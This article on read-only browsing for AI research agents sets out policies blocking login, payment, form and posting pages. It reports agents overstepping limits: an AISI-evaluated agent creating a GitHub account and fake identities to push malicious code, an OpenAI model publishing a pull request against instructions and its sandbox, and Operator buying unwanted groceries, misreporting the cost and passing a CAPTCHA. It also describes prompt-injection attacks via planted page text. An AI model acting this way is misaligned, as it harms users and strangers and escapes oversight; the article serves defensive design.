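# Read-only browsing for research agents: blocking login, checkout and posting pages by default

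## What does it mean for a research agent to read but not act?

Read-only browsing is an access policy for AI agents that gather information on the web. The software that runs the agent lets it open almost any public page but blocks the pages and requests it would use to log in, pay, submit a form or publish something. The policy restricts pages by their purpose, whereas a more common control allows only the domains on an administrator's list. Few systems apply the whole policy, but parts of it exist separately in commercial tools, research prototypes and much older computer-security practice.

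### The agent and its loop

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching for, opening and reading web pages over many steps. It uses a language model, which produces text and cannot contact a website by itself. The model writes a proposed step in a fixed format, such as a search query or a page address. An ordinary program carries out the step and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then proposes the next step. *OpenSaC* (2026), which presents a software library for such agents, describes this loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and a single search or page-reading action, as the conventional design. Read-only browsing depends on the program's ability to block any step the model proposes, since every step passes through it.

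A research agent can work with very few actions. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the same three actions to agents that look for a specific fact and agents that combine many sources into a report. Both can search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026) uses the same three actions as OpenAI's tool and compares them to how people do research: they start with a broad query, open what looks promising, skim for the relevant passage and then refine the query. An agent with only these tools cannot press a button or type into a checkout form.

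It also misses a good deal. The failures that Yu and colleagues catalogue include pages whose content appears only through interaction, so developers often give the agent a full browser. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a loop in which the program turns the current page into text for the model, the model returns actions such as navigate, click, type or finish, and the program performs them in the browser.

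With a browser, reading and acting no longer come as separate tools. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that the same click tool may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the element under it and the scripts on the page. Their system, a security layer for browser agents, always allows tools that only observe the page already open and always blocks tools that run arbitrary code. Clicking and navigating to an address fall in between, and the system treats both as potentially consequential on a site where the user may have an account.

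*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs a browser agent, separates agents that only read from those that can also act. Its assistant agent has no click or type tool and can only summarise, extract and guide. Its research agent can navigate, click and type, often only in search bars, and so risks changing something unintentionally. Read-only browsing is mainly a policy for agents that have these extra tools.

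### What happens when a browser opens a page

To open a page, a browser sends a request to a server. The request contains an address and a method, such as GET, which normally fetches something, or POST, which normally delivers something. The server returns a response, usually the text and layout of the page, and the browser displays it. A form is a part of the page with fields and a button, and pressing the button sends the contents of the fields in a new request.

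MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* explains that HTTP, the protocol for these exchanges, is stateless by default, meaning that it does not link one request to the next. Websites can link requests using cookies, small pieces of data that a server sends to a browser and the browser sends back with later requests to the same server. CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of a computer-security textbook, describes how logging in uses them. The user sends a name and password, and the server generates a session token and sends it to the browser as a cookie. This starts a logged-in session, during which the site treats every request from the browser as coming from that account holder.

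A site checks the password once, at login. After that, any click carries the account holder's authority, whether a person or a program makes it. Blocking login pages therefore protects only a browser that starts without cookies. An agent working in someone's everyday browser, already signed in to mail, bank and shop accounts, may never reach a login page.

Browsers separate sites by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port of a web address. The same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading the pages of another. It does not restrict an agent, which can read a page on one site and then type into a form on another. Hossen observes that the agent therefore becomes a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart. One danger is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

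The other danger is a state-changing action, which alters something on a website or in the world, such as placing an order, posting a comment or creating an account. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that software can best catch these actions in the requests they produce. A click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning, but a POST request to the page where users of the code-hosting site GitLab manage their SSH keys adds a login key to the account.

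### Why a read-only task is not enough

Giving an agent a task that involves only reading does not ensure that it will only read. A page or file may contain text that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The user's task and the page's text both reach the model as language, and current models cannot reliably separate them.

Hossen tested how this affects a reading task. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had to summarise a page about a billing export. According to a two-sentence note planted on the page, the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agents followed the link, pressed the button that gave an outside application access to the account, and then wrote the summary. In a second scenario, the user delegated some setup work in general terms, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing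 events. Across both scenarios, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs without a defence. It occurred in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the planted one.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given an added instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page still succeeded. A server check that compared each request with what the task had authorised worked far better. It rejected the request in all 70 attack runs, although the agents sent it every time. The test sites were Hossen's own and required no fresh login or outside confirmation at the point of approval, so the figures show how the agents behaved but don't estimate how often real accounts would be compromised. They are still strong evidence against relying on an instruction in the prompt. Drawing on a year of running an agent in production, Vardanyan also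 concludes that code outside the model should set the limits.

### The decision rule

A page type is what a page is for, whatever domain it is on. The policy distinguishes reading, identity (logging in, for example), payment, form submission (lodging an application or an enquiry) and posting. For every page that the agent tries to open, and every request that it tries to send, the software applies a short rule:

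1. If the page or request serves only reading, allow it.
2. If it serves identity, payment, form submission or posting, refuse it.
3. If the software cannot classify it, display the page without letting the agent act on it, or refuse it outright.

A system can show an agent a page without letting it act there. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, demonstrates this on a game's web page. With read permission, the agent sees the history of past games, but solid boxes cover the delete buttons until it has write permission. An operator who blocks such pages entirely loses access to more pages but avoids the risk of disabling the wrong parts of a page.

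The policy is default-deny for actions, meaning that it refuses any action it does not expressly permit. The agent may read pages, but it may not do anything else until someone grants an exception. This rule doesn't limit which sites the agent can visit. It may read most of the public web, including an installer's homepage that nobody has vetted as well as a ministry's.

A domain allowlist, by contrast, lists the only domains an agent may contact. By itself, it restricts where the agent goes but not what it does there, so allowing a shop's domain allows both its product pages and its checkout. OpenAI's search tool, for instance, accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Vardanyan would combine the two controls by confining a research agent to chosen domains and blocking it from page elements containing words such as "send", "post" or "delete".

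### Where the principles come from

The reasoning behind the rule dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. Its glossary illustrates "permission" by contrasting permission to READ with permission to WRITE, and read-only browsing applies the same contrast to the web.

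Default-deny follows the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. It bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so anything nobody considered stays closed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot enter through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency.

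Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default because of how mistakes show up. If a mechanism requires explicit permission, a mistake tends to block legitimate access, and somebody soon notices. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to allow access that should have been refused, and normal use may never reveal it. For a browsing agent, the first kind of mistake is a false deny, where the policy refuses a harmless read and leaves a visible gap in the answer. The second is a false allow, where the policy permits an action it should have refused, such as a purchase that the user may not discover until the order arrives.

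This argument also shows how easily a builder could get the policy wrong. "Block login, checkout and posting pages" is, on its own, a list of exclusions, so it would not block a checkout that the software failed to recognise. The third line of the rule addresses this by disabling the buttons on any page the software cannot classify, but it does not help when the software confidently mistakes a checkout for an article.

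Under least privilege, another of the eight principles, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that compares prices, for example, does not need permission to buy anything. Meng and colleagues start from the same principle in their work on browser agents.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking every request, including those that don't directly follow a decision by the model. This now matters in practice because *OpenSaC* has agents group search and reading steps into programs that run without returning each result to the model. A check tied to the model's turns would miss the steps inside such a program.

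Exceptions to the read-only default can follow the principle of separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys to open. The agent may propose a purchase, but a person has to approve it.

### Six pages about heat pumps

Suppose a household asks a research agent which heat pump would be cheapest after subsidies. The agent starts in a fresh browser with no cookies and comes across six pages.

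| Page | Page type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's page with specifications | Reading | Allow |
| Forum thread on running costs | Reading, with a reply box | Allow the thread, refuse the reply |
| Retailer's product page | Reading, with a basket button | Allow the page, refuse the button |
| Government subsidy database | Reading, by way of a search form | Allow the page; allow the search if the software recognises it as a lookup, otherwise display only |
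| Newspaper article behind a login wall | Identity | Refuse |
| Retailer's checkout | Payment | Refuse |

The manufacturer's page poses no problem. The forum thread is the most exposed of the six to prompt injection, since any member can write in it. The policy still lets the agent read the thread, but limits the damage by blocking it from logging in, placing an order or posting a reply, even if a planted instruction tells it to.

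Allowing or blocking a whole product page would be too coarse. The agent can read the price there, but the same page has a button that starts an order, so the rule covers requests as well as pages. The checkout page is on the same domain, and only its purpose distinguishes it from the product page.

The subsidy database is the hard case because its search form, which only retrieves records, works much like the form a homeowner submits to claim the grant. Both have fields and a button that sends a request. An operator who blocked all forms would prevent false applications but lose the subsidy figures, which answer half of the household's question. Allowing the search, however, discloses whatever the agent types, perhaps a postcode or an income bracket. Zverev and colleagues class even filling in a form as an action that can send data out before submission.

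The agent stops at the newspaper's login wall and has to find the same news elsewhere or report that it could not read the article. It also stops at the checkout, even if this retailer adds delivery and installation charges only at that stage. In that case, the price it gives the household leaves out those charges, and the agent should say so in its answer.

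## Which pages are denied, and what harm does each denial prevent?

The policy denies identity, payment, form submission and posting pages. The login wall and the checkout that stopped the heat-pump agent belong to the first two categories. On all four kinds of page, an agent can make changes that last after the browser closes.

Such a change is more serious the more damage it does and the harder it is to undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the browser agent it released that January, ranks tasks and actions on both counts. Who bears the harm also matters, because users can accept a risk to their own money but not on a stranger's behalf.

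### One denial, three causes

An agent may press a harmful button because the model has made a mistake, because the website contains a planted instruction, or because the user wants the harm. OpenAI's system card distinguishes the same three causes and describes separate safeguards for each. Denying a page type covers all three, because the software checks what a request would do, regardless of why the model proposed it.

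Agents make mistakes often enough to matter. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

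An agent can make errors by carrying out a task badly even though it understands it, or by misunderstanding what the user wants. OpenAI (2025) makes this distinction in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and loses all the files on it.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied misunderstandings of this kind. They used 66 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary jobs on a desktop computer, with nothing hostile on the machine. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and, for each harm, a slight rewording of the instruction that would make it more likely. This gave 361 starting points. An agent carried out the reworded instruction, and another model checked the record of its actions for harm. If it found none, the system reworded the instruction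 again, up to ten times. Other models rejected any wording that was unrealistic or asked for the harm outright. In one example, the user wanted a restricted account for remote login, and the agent switched on password login for the whole machine.

The search often found wordings that led agents to do harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something harmful from up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% in tasks that spanned several applications. For Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. These figures exclude any task whose original wording had led to harm in five trial runs. Claude Opus 4.5, tested on a sample of 120 starting points, did harm from roughly 86% of them. The automatic evaluator rated the harm as high or critical for about a tenth of Haiku's starting points. Three researchers checked samples by hand. They confirmed 79.5% of the harms the evaluator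 had flagged and agreed with it on 98% of the runs it had rated harmless. The wordings also worked on other agents. When seven more agents each received 117 human-verified instructions three times, 35% to 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

These percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong, because the method is designed to find wordings that cause failures. The tasks also ran on a desktop, and the agents date from 2025 and early 2026. The pattern behind the failures is more useful here than the rates. Jones and colleagues found that agents were not reliably cautious when an instruction left a limit unstated, so a vague request to clean up led them to delete too much. Research requests often leave limits unstated too, since hardly anyone who asks for the cheapest flight adds that the agent should not book it.

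An attacker can attempt prompt injection without controlling a website, for example by posting a comment on it. For *Mind the Web* (2025), Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues built a travel site called City-Explorer, planted malicious text and images in its visitor comments, and gave four browser agents harmless tasks such as summarising a page. They demonstrated nine kinds of attack. In further trials with one agent, Browser Use, they ran each combination of attack and model 20 times and report success rates of 80% to 100%, sometimes after rewording the planted text. Five of the nine attacks depend on something the agent holds, such as a logged-in session, a stored password or access to files. The other four, which include false summaries and abandoned tasks, only require the agent to read a page, so denying the four categories of page does little to prevent them.

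Some users want an agent to send spam, commit fraud or create fake accounts in bulk. OpenAI forbids these uses and trains its agents to refuse them. On an internal test, the first Operator refused 97% of tasks that involved illicit activity, and OpenAI reports that a later version refused all of them. But a model can refuse only the misuse it recognises, and a single sign-up or product review looks innocent. A rule based on page type doesn't require judging the user's purpose. However, it restrains a dishonest user only if someone else, such as an employer or the company that runs the agent, controls the exceptions, because a user who can edit the policy can switch it off.

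### Identity

Identity pages let a user create, log in to or change an account, or give an outside application access to it. They include sign-up, login, password reset, account settings and the consent screen for outside applications. Denying these pages also reduces the harm in the other three categories, because an agent without an account has no saved card to charge and usually no name to post under.

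When the account already exists, its owner bears most of the harm. In one task that Shapira and colleagues gave to Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser, the agent sent a stored Facebook password to a server that the attacker controlled. The researchers used a test account, but a real owner would have had to change the password quickly and could not have undone the exposure of anything the attacker read before then. Password reset is worse, because an attacker who receives the recovery message can take over the account. Access granted on a consent screen is easier to reverse in principle, because the owner can withdraw it. The owner has to notice it first, though, and the agents in Hossen's tests granted access in the middle of a summarising task.

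The harm from sign-up falls mainly on other people. The site gains an account with no person behind it, and anyone the account contacts is dealing with someone who doesn't exist. Agents could already do much of this in January 2025, when Operator succeeded in 60% of attempts at a test that involved registering with a cloud provider and renting a powerful processor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since documented an attempted attack in which an agent signed up for an account. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a cybersecurity evaluation that ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public open-source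 project. It created a GitHub account to do this, according to the technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. It also invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of the project to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. Still, strangers had to spot and reject the code, and AISI concedes that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant. The accounts also remained after the run that created them, and later agents found and reused some.

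The circumstances differed greatly from those of a research task. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and AISI cannot say how far that agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use, but it does show that an agent with a hard goal and an open connection may create accounts that nobody asked for. AISI's response includes finer network controls for such tests, and staff must now justify internet access, which they used to grant by default.

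### Payment

On a payment page, an agent can spend the user's money on a purchase, subscription or donation, or transfer it. It doesn't need to know a card number, because many shops store one with the account.

The best-documented case began as a research task in early 2025, when the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In an article that the NZ Herald republished, he says he gave the agent his address and logged it in to grocery services without thinking about the cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler had left his computer when his phone alerted him to a purchase.

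The eggs that arrived at his door cost $13.19, more than twice the price at the other shop. A tip and charges for priority, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* also gives. Operator reported $19.68, so a user who relied on its summary would have had the wrong figure as well as the unwanted order.

Nothing in Fowler's account suggests a planted instruction, and OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Operator should have asked before buying. In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation and failed to ask in about one in twelve. Fowler's groceries are an example of such a failure, though a single case doesn't change the estimate. Confirmation makes sense for an agent whose job includes shopping, but an agent that only has to report a price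 loses little if checkout is blocked, and the block works whether or not the model would have asked.

Shops also design pages to increase what people spend, and these designs can influence an agent without any hidden instruction. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, which are interface designs meant to steer users into choices they did not intend, such as a premium delivery option that is already ticked. The dark patterns worked on the agents in 60% to 79% of the 600 generated tasks and 55% to 71% of the 100 tasks copied from live sites, compared with 31% and 33% for people. Without the dark patterns, the agents succeeded at the generated tasks almost every time and never ended up with the unwanted result.

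Designs that slip extra items or costs into an order caught 55% of the human participants and between 50% and 86% of the agents, depending on the system, so people did not do better than every agent. Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and those that reason for longer are more susceptible, although GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in their main comparison. If the agent cannot complete the order, the user does not pay the surcharge, but it may still distort the price the agent reports.

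The user bears most of the loss from an unwanted payment, and the shop has to handle any cancellation or return. How much the user can recover depends on the payment. A shop may take back shoes but not groceries, and cancelling a subscription stops the next charge but may not refund the last one. A large transfer to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. OpenAI gives such a transfer as an example of a severe mistake, and it had Operator refuse banking transactions outright instead of asking for confirmation.

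### Form submission

A form submission gives information to an organisation that will act on it. This category includes job applications, bookings, contact forms and official filings, but not search forms.

Blocking these pages prevents commitments and statements that the user never meant to make. An employer may receive an unwanted application with errors in it, and an official filing may contain a false declaration in the user's name. Staff waste time on enquiries that nobody needs, and an accidental booking takes a slot from another patient or diner. A booking is usually easy to cancel if someone notices in time. The user can withdraw an application, but the recipient may already have read it, and correcting an official filing may take a formal procedure.

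This category has less documented harm than payment or posting. The closest case, from the City-Explorer tests, is a data leak rather than an unwanted commitment. When asked to summarise a page, Browser Use submitted the contents of a file from the user's computer to the attacker's website. The file held only network settings, but Shapira and colleagues warn that the same attack could reach sensitive documents. Refusing form submissions closes one route for such leaks, but an agent can also leak data through the URLs it opens.

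Developers already treat submission as a step that needs a person's involvement. Fowler reports that OpenAI wanted Operator to decline sensitive tasks such as filling out a job application. In an OpenAI practice exercise for developers, the user approves a fictional reservation before the program submits it. A research agent has less reason to submit anything, so the case for denying these pages rests more on how little useful work this would block than on a record of past damage.

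### Posting

Posting means submitting content that other people will read or use, such as a comment, a review, a message, an upload or an edit to a shared page. If it carries the user's name, it can damage their reputation. The site has to moderate it, and readers may believe it.

In one City-Explorer test, a user who had logged in to the site asked Operator for a summary and told it to handle the whole task while the user was away. Text planted on the page led Operator to also publish a nonsense comment in the user's name, without asking for approval or warning of a possible injection. Shapira and colleagues found this result much harder to produce when the user had not delegated the whole task, so the test doesn't represent Operator's usual behaviour. It still matters for research agents, because people often leave them to work alone. In another test, Do Browser posted a false confession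 of theft on the user's Twitter account, which the researchers had set up for the purpose.

An agent can publish something against its instructions even when no hostile text prompts it to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes an internal model that had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's rules, however, entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code on GitHub that anyone can read. The model followed the contest's rules and published its method, although its test environment was supposed to block outside access.

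OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Deleting a post therefore does not undo the disclosure. The damage was mild, since the post revealed a useful technique that OpenAI had meant to keep internal, but a client's confidential figures would have spread in the same way. The case also shows that a denial protects only as far as it is enforced. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they hit the same barrier, and OpenAI reports that this one kept trying.

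Private messages belong in the category too. They reach fewer people than public comments, but the sender has just as little control over them once they arrive.

### The borderline cases

Many elements of ordinary pages don't fit neatly into any of the four definitions. Most of these cases can be settled by asking whether the step would leave something behind in someone's name or records, and whether taking it would mean making a statement that only a person can truthfully make.

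The agent should be allowed to use search boxes and filters. Searching a site for "heat pump noise" returns a list of results, and sorting that list by price changes nothing for anyone else. The operator should still keep the user's private details out of the agent's queries. Buttons that save a search or set up a price alert should be blocked, even if they sit beside the filters, because they create a lasting record and usually require an account or an email address.

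Cookie banners ask for consent to tracking and often cover the text that the agent came to read. Blocking every page that has one would deny the agent too many pages. The agent may press a button that rejects optional cookies, and the browser may hide the banner without answering it, but the agent should not accept on the user's behalf. Accepting could permit months of tracking in the user's own browser, though it would do little damage in a fresh browser that the operator discards after each task. Cuvin and colleagues include all-or-nothing cookie acceptance among the forced choices they count as dark patterns, which is another reason not to leave this decision to the model.

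Add-to-cart pages should also be denied by default, though they are the closest call. Adding an item to a cart is the first step of an order, the cart may persist in the user's account, and on some sites it holds stock that another customer wants. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of Operator's standing instructions, requires the agent to ask before it submits a purchase but not before it adds items to a cart. That suits a shopping agent, and it can help with research too, because a shop may show its delivery charges only in the cart. Fowler had told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. If price research requires a cart, an operator can grant an exception for a browser with no account and no saved card, where a mistake cannot turn into a purchase.

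The agent should not submit even a small form such as a newsletter sign-up. Signing up discloses an email address, possibly a stranger's if the agent enters the wrong one. Unsubscribing stops the messages but does not remove the address from every list it has reached.

Age gates are denied because passing one usually means pressing a button to declare that the visitor is over 18, and the agent has no age to declare. The user can answer the question and let the agent read on. Having to do so will annoy someone researching wine prices or alcohol policy, and an operator who knows that all its users are adults could reasonably relax the rule. A gate that asks for an identity document belongs with the identity pages and should stay blocked.

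There is a clearer case for denying CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and tick-boxes that sites use to keep out automated visitors. An agent that completes one falsely claims to the site's owner that it is human. OpenAI has its browser agent ask the user before responding to a CAPTCHA, but this has not always happened in practice. The Independent reported that ChatGPT's agent ticked a "Verify you are human" box and explained that it had to prove it was not a bot. A research agent should stop at a CAPTCHA and either look for another source or hand the page to a person.

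The defaults below apply until an operator grants an exception.

| Category | Harm, and who bears it | Can it be undone? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account takeover or leaked data (user); fake accounts (site and the people they contact) | Partly: owners can change passwords and sites can delete accounts, but nobody can recall copied data | Refuse, including CAPTCHAs; leave age gates to the user |
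| Payment | Unwanted purchases, subscriptions or transfers (user); returns and cancellations (shop) | Often for goods, sometimes for subscriptions, rarely for transfers | Refuse, including add-to-cart |
| Form submission | Unwanted commitments, false statements or leaked data (user); wasted time and lost slots (organisation and other applicants) | Bookings usually; applications and filings only in part | Refuse, including newsletter sign-up and cookie acceptance; allow search boxes, filters and cookie rejection |
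| Posting | Damaged reputation or disclosed secrets (user); moderation work (site); deception (readers) | The author or site can delete the post, but readers may have copied or acted on it | Refuse |

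## Do websites and the law separate reading from acting?

An operator blocks identity, payment, form and posting pages to protect users and strangers. Websites and courts also treat some pages differently from others, mostly for other reasons. US anti-hacking law distinguishes public pages from pages behind a login, but not reading from acting. Websites are less consistent. Amazon's general rules keep crawlers out of accounts and baskets but allow them on product pages, yet Amazon refuses dozens of AI agents altogether. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has built tools to help agents buy.

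### Public pages and logins in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, can apply to a program that only reads web pages. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a company suing under the provision at issue must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also show a resulting loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It does not have to show that the defendant bought or posted anything. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every commercial web server.

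In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorized access to a computer. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because his job entitled him to use the database, whatever his motive. The law firm ZwillGen calls this a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either may enter a given part of a computer system or may not. The Court left open whether a contract or written policy can bar access, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

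The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to the web in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop. The court reasoned that a page open to the public has no gate, so reading it after such an order is probably not access without authorization. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case runs. The court also noted that a website might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

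*Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) was a contract dispute. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts and sold data collected from public pages on both services. A federal trial judge in California ruled that Meta's terms governed what people did while using their accounts and did not forbid collecting public data while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had taken anything from behind a login. The ruling rests on the wording of Meta's terms, so it does not decide the case of a logged-out visitor to a site whose terms expressly ban automated reading.

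### Amazon v. Perplexity

These cases involved companies that collected data in bulk. A 2025 dispute involved an agent that carries out a single task for one user. The AI company Perplexity had released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step.

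In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of logging in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon and of misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued the following month. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet* reports that in March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. She reasoned that the agent had the customer's permission but also needed Amazon's. Her order did not cover public product pages.

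The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. That word covers people and companies, and Judge Smith treated the Assistant as a tool. *Van Buren* had defined access as entry, so he had to decide whether Perplexity had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. He concluded that it had not, because the browser on the customer's machine requests the pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only exchange screenshots and instructions with that machine. For the purposes of the CFAA, the customer was therefore the one visiting Amazon.

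The CFAA's status as a mainly criminal statute also supported this reading, because courts resolve genuine ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. So did the risk that Amazon's interpretation would expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Smith came closest to separating reading from acting when he discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, an earlier case about a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial court in that case found no violation. Smith observed that the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively, but this did not change the outcome, because the customer was the one accessing Amazon whether the Assistant looked for a product or bought it.

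The court did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorization, or whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort. It also left open whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Many research agents run on their operators' servers and contact websites directly, so their operators cannot rely on the argument about control that worked for Comet. An operator can still point to *hiQ* if the agent reads only public pages, but neither decision clearly protects the operator if the agent reads inside a customer's account. Staying logged out therefore matters more for an agent in the cloud than for one on the user's laptop.

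Amazon went back to the trial court after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon's amended complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the trial judge indicated at a November hearing that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had removed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet decided the whole dispute.

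### Robots.txt and the agents it names

Since 1994, websites have been able to guide automated visitors with robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of the site. Each block of rules names a visitor by its user-agent string, the label that software sends with a request, and lists the paths that visitor should avoid. `Disallow: /` covers the whole site. A block addressed to `*` applies to every visitor the file does not name.

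Nothing technical forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the large search engines have consistently followed it, whereas scrapers meant to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. They conclude that such a file can coordinate parties whose interests already agree but cannot make conflicting interests agree.

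Search Engine Journal fetched Amazon's robots.txt file on 22 September 2026. Its general rules disallow the cart, sign-in and account paths but leave product pages open, which is close to read-only browsing. The paths can also be a clue to what a page is for. But 100 of the file's 101 blocks disallow the whole site for a named agent. They name 99 agents (one appears twice), including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and Google's shopping agent.

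On Amazon, a crawler that the file does not name may read a product page, but GPTBot may not. This gives operators a bad incentive to disguise their agents, because an agent that announces itself under a name the file lists loses access to the whole shop, while one that passes for an ordinary browser keeps it unless Amazon detects it by other means.

### Muse, JPMorgan and Cloudflare

Amazon did detect one such agent that month. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that browses and shops for its user from a computer in the cloud. Muse has no user-agent string of its own in Meta's crawler documentation, so Amazon could not name it in robots.txt. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use.

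The notice relied on a contract with the shopper because Meta was not a party to it. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin reports that Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data. Meta's published design keeps credentials in a separate service on each user's virtual machine and gives the model only placeholders for them. Search Engine Journal found neither an independent check of this design nor published evidence for Amazon's claim. Amazon has not explained how it told Muse apart from human shoppers, so other websites may not be able to copy the block.

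A logged-out research agent would avoid the complaints about credentials and account data, but it could still draw the complaint about identification. It would also threaten Amazon's advertising income, which was more than $68 billion in 2025 and depends on people looking at Amazon's pages. An agent that reads a page and reports only the price deprives Amazon of that attention, even if it never buys anything.

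JPMorgan Chase objects more specifically to what agents do inside accounts. Some agents transfer money with shared login details and screen scraping, in which software reads and operates a web page made for people. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that the bank's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called these methods "not secure" on its October earnings call and said that the bank blocks them where it can. He also warned that customers who share their credentials could be responsible for an agent's unwanted actions. Engadget names no other bank, so JPMorgan's position may not represent banks in general. Still, its objection matches the reasons for denying identity and payment pages, and an agent that reads the bank's published mortgage rates uses neither method.

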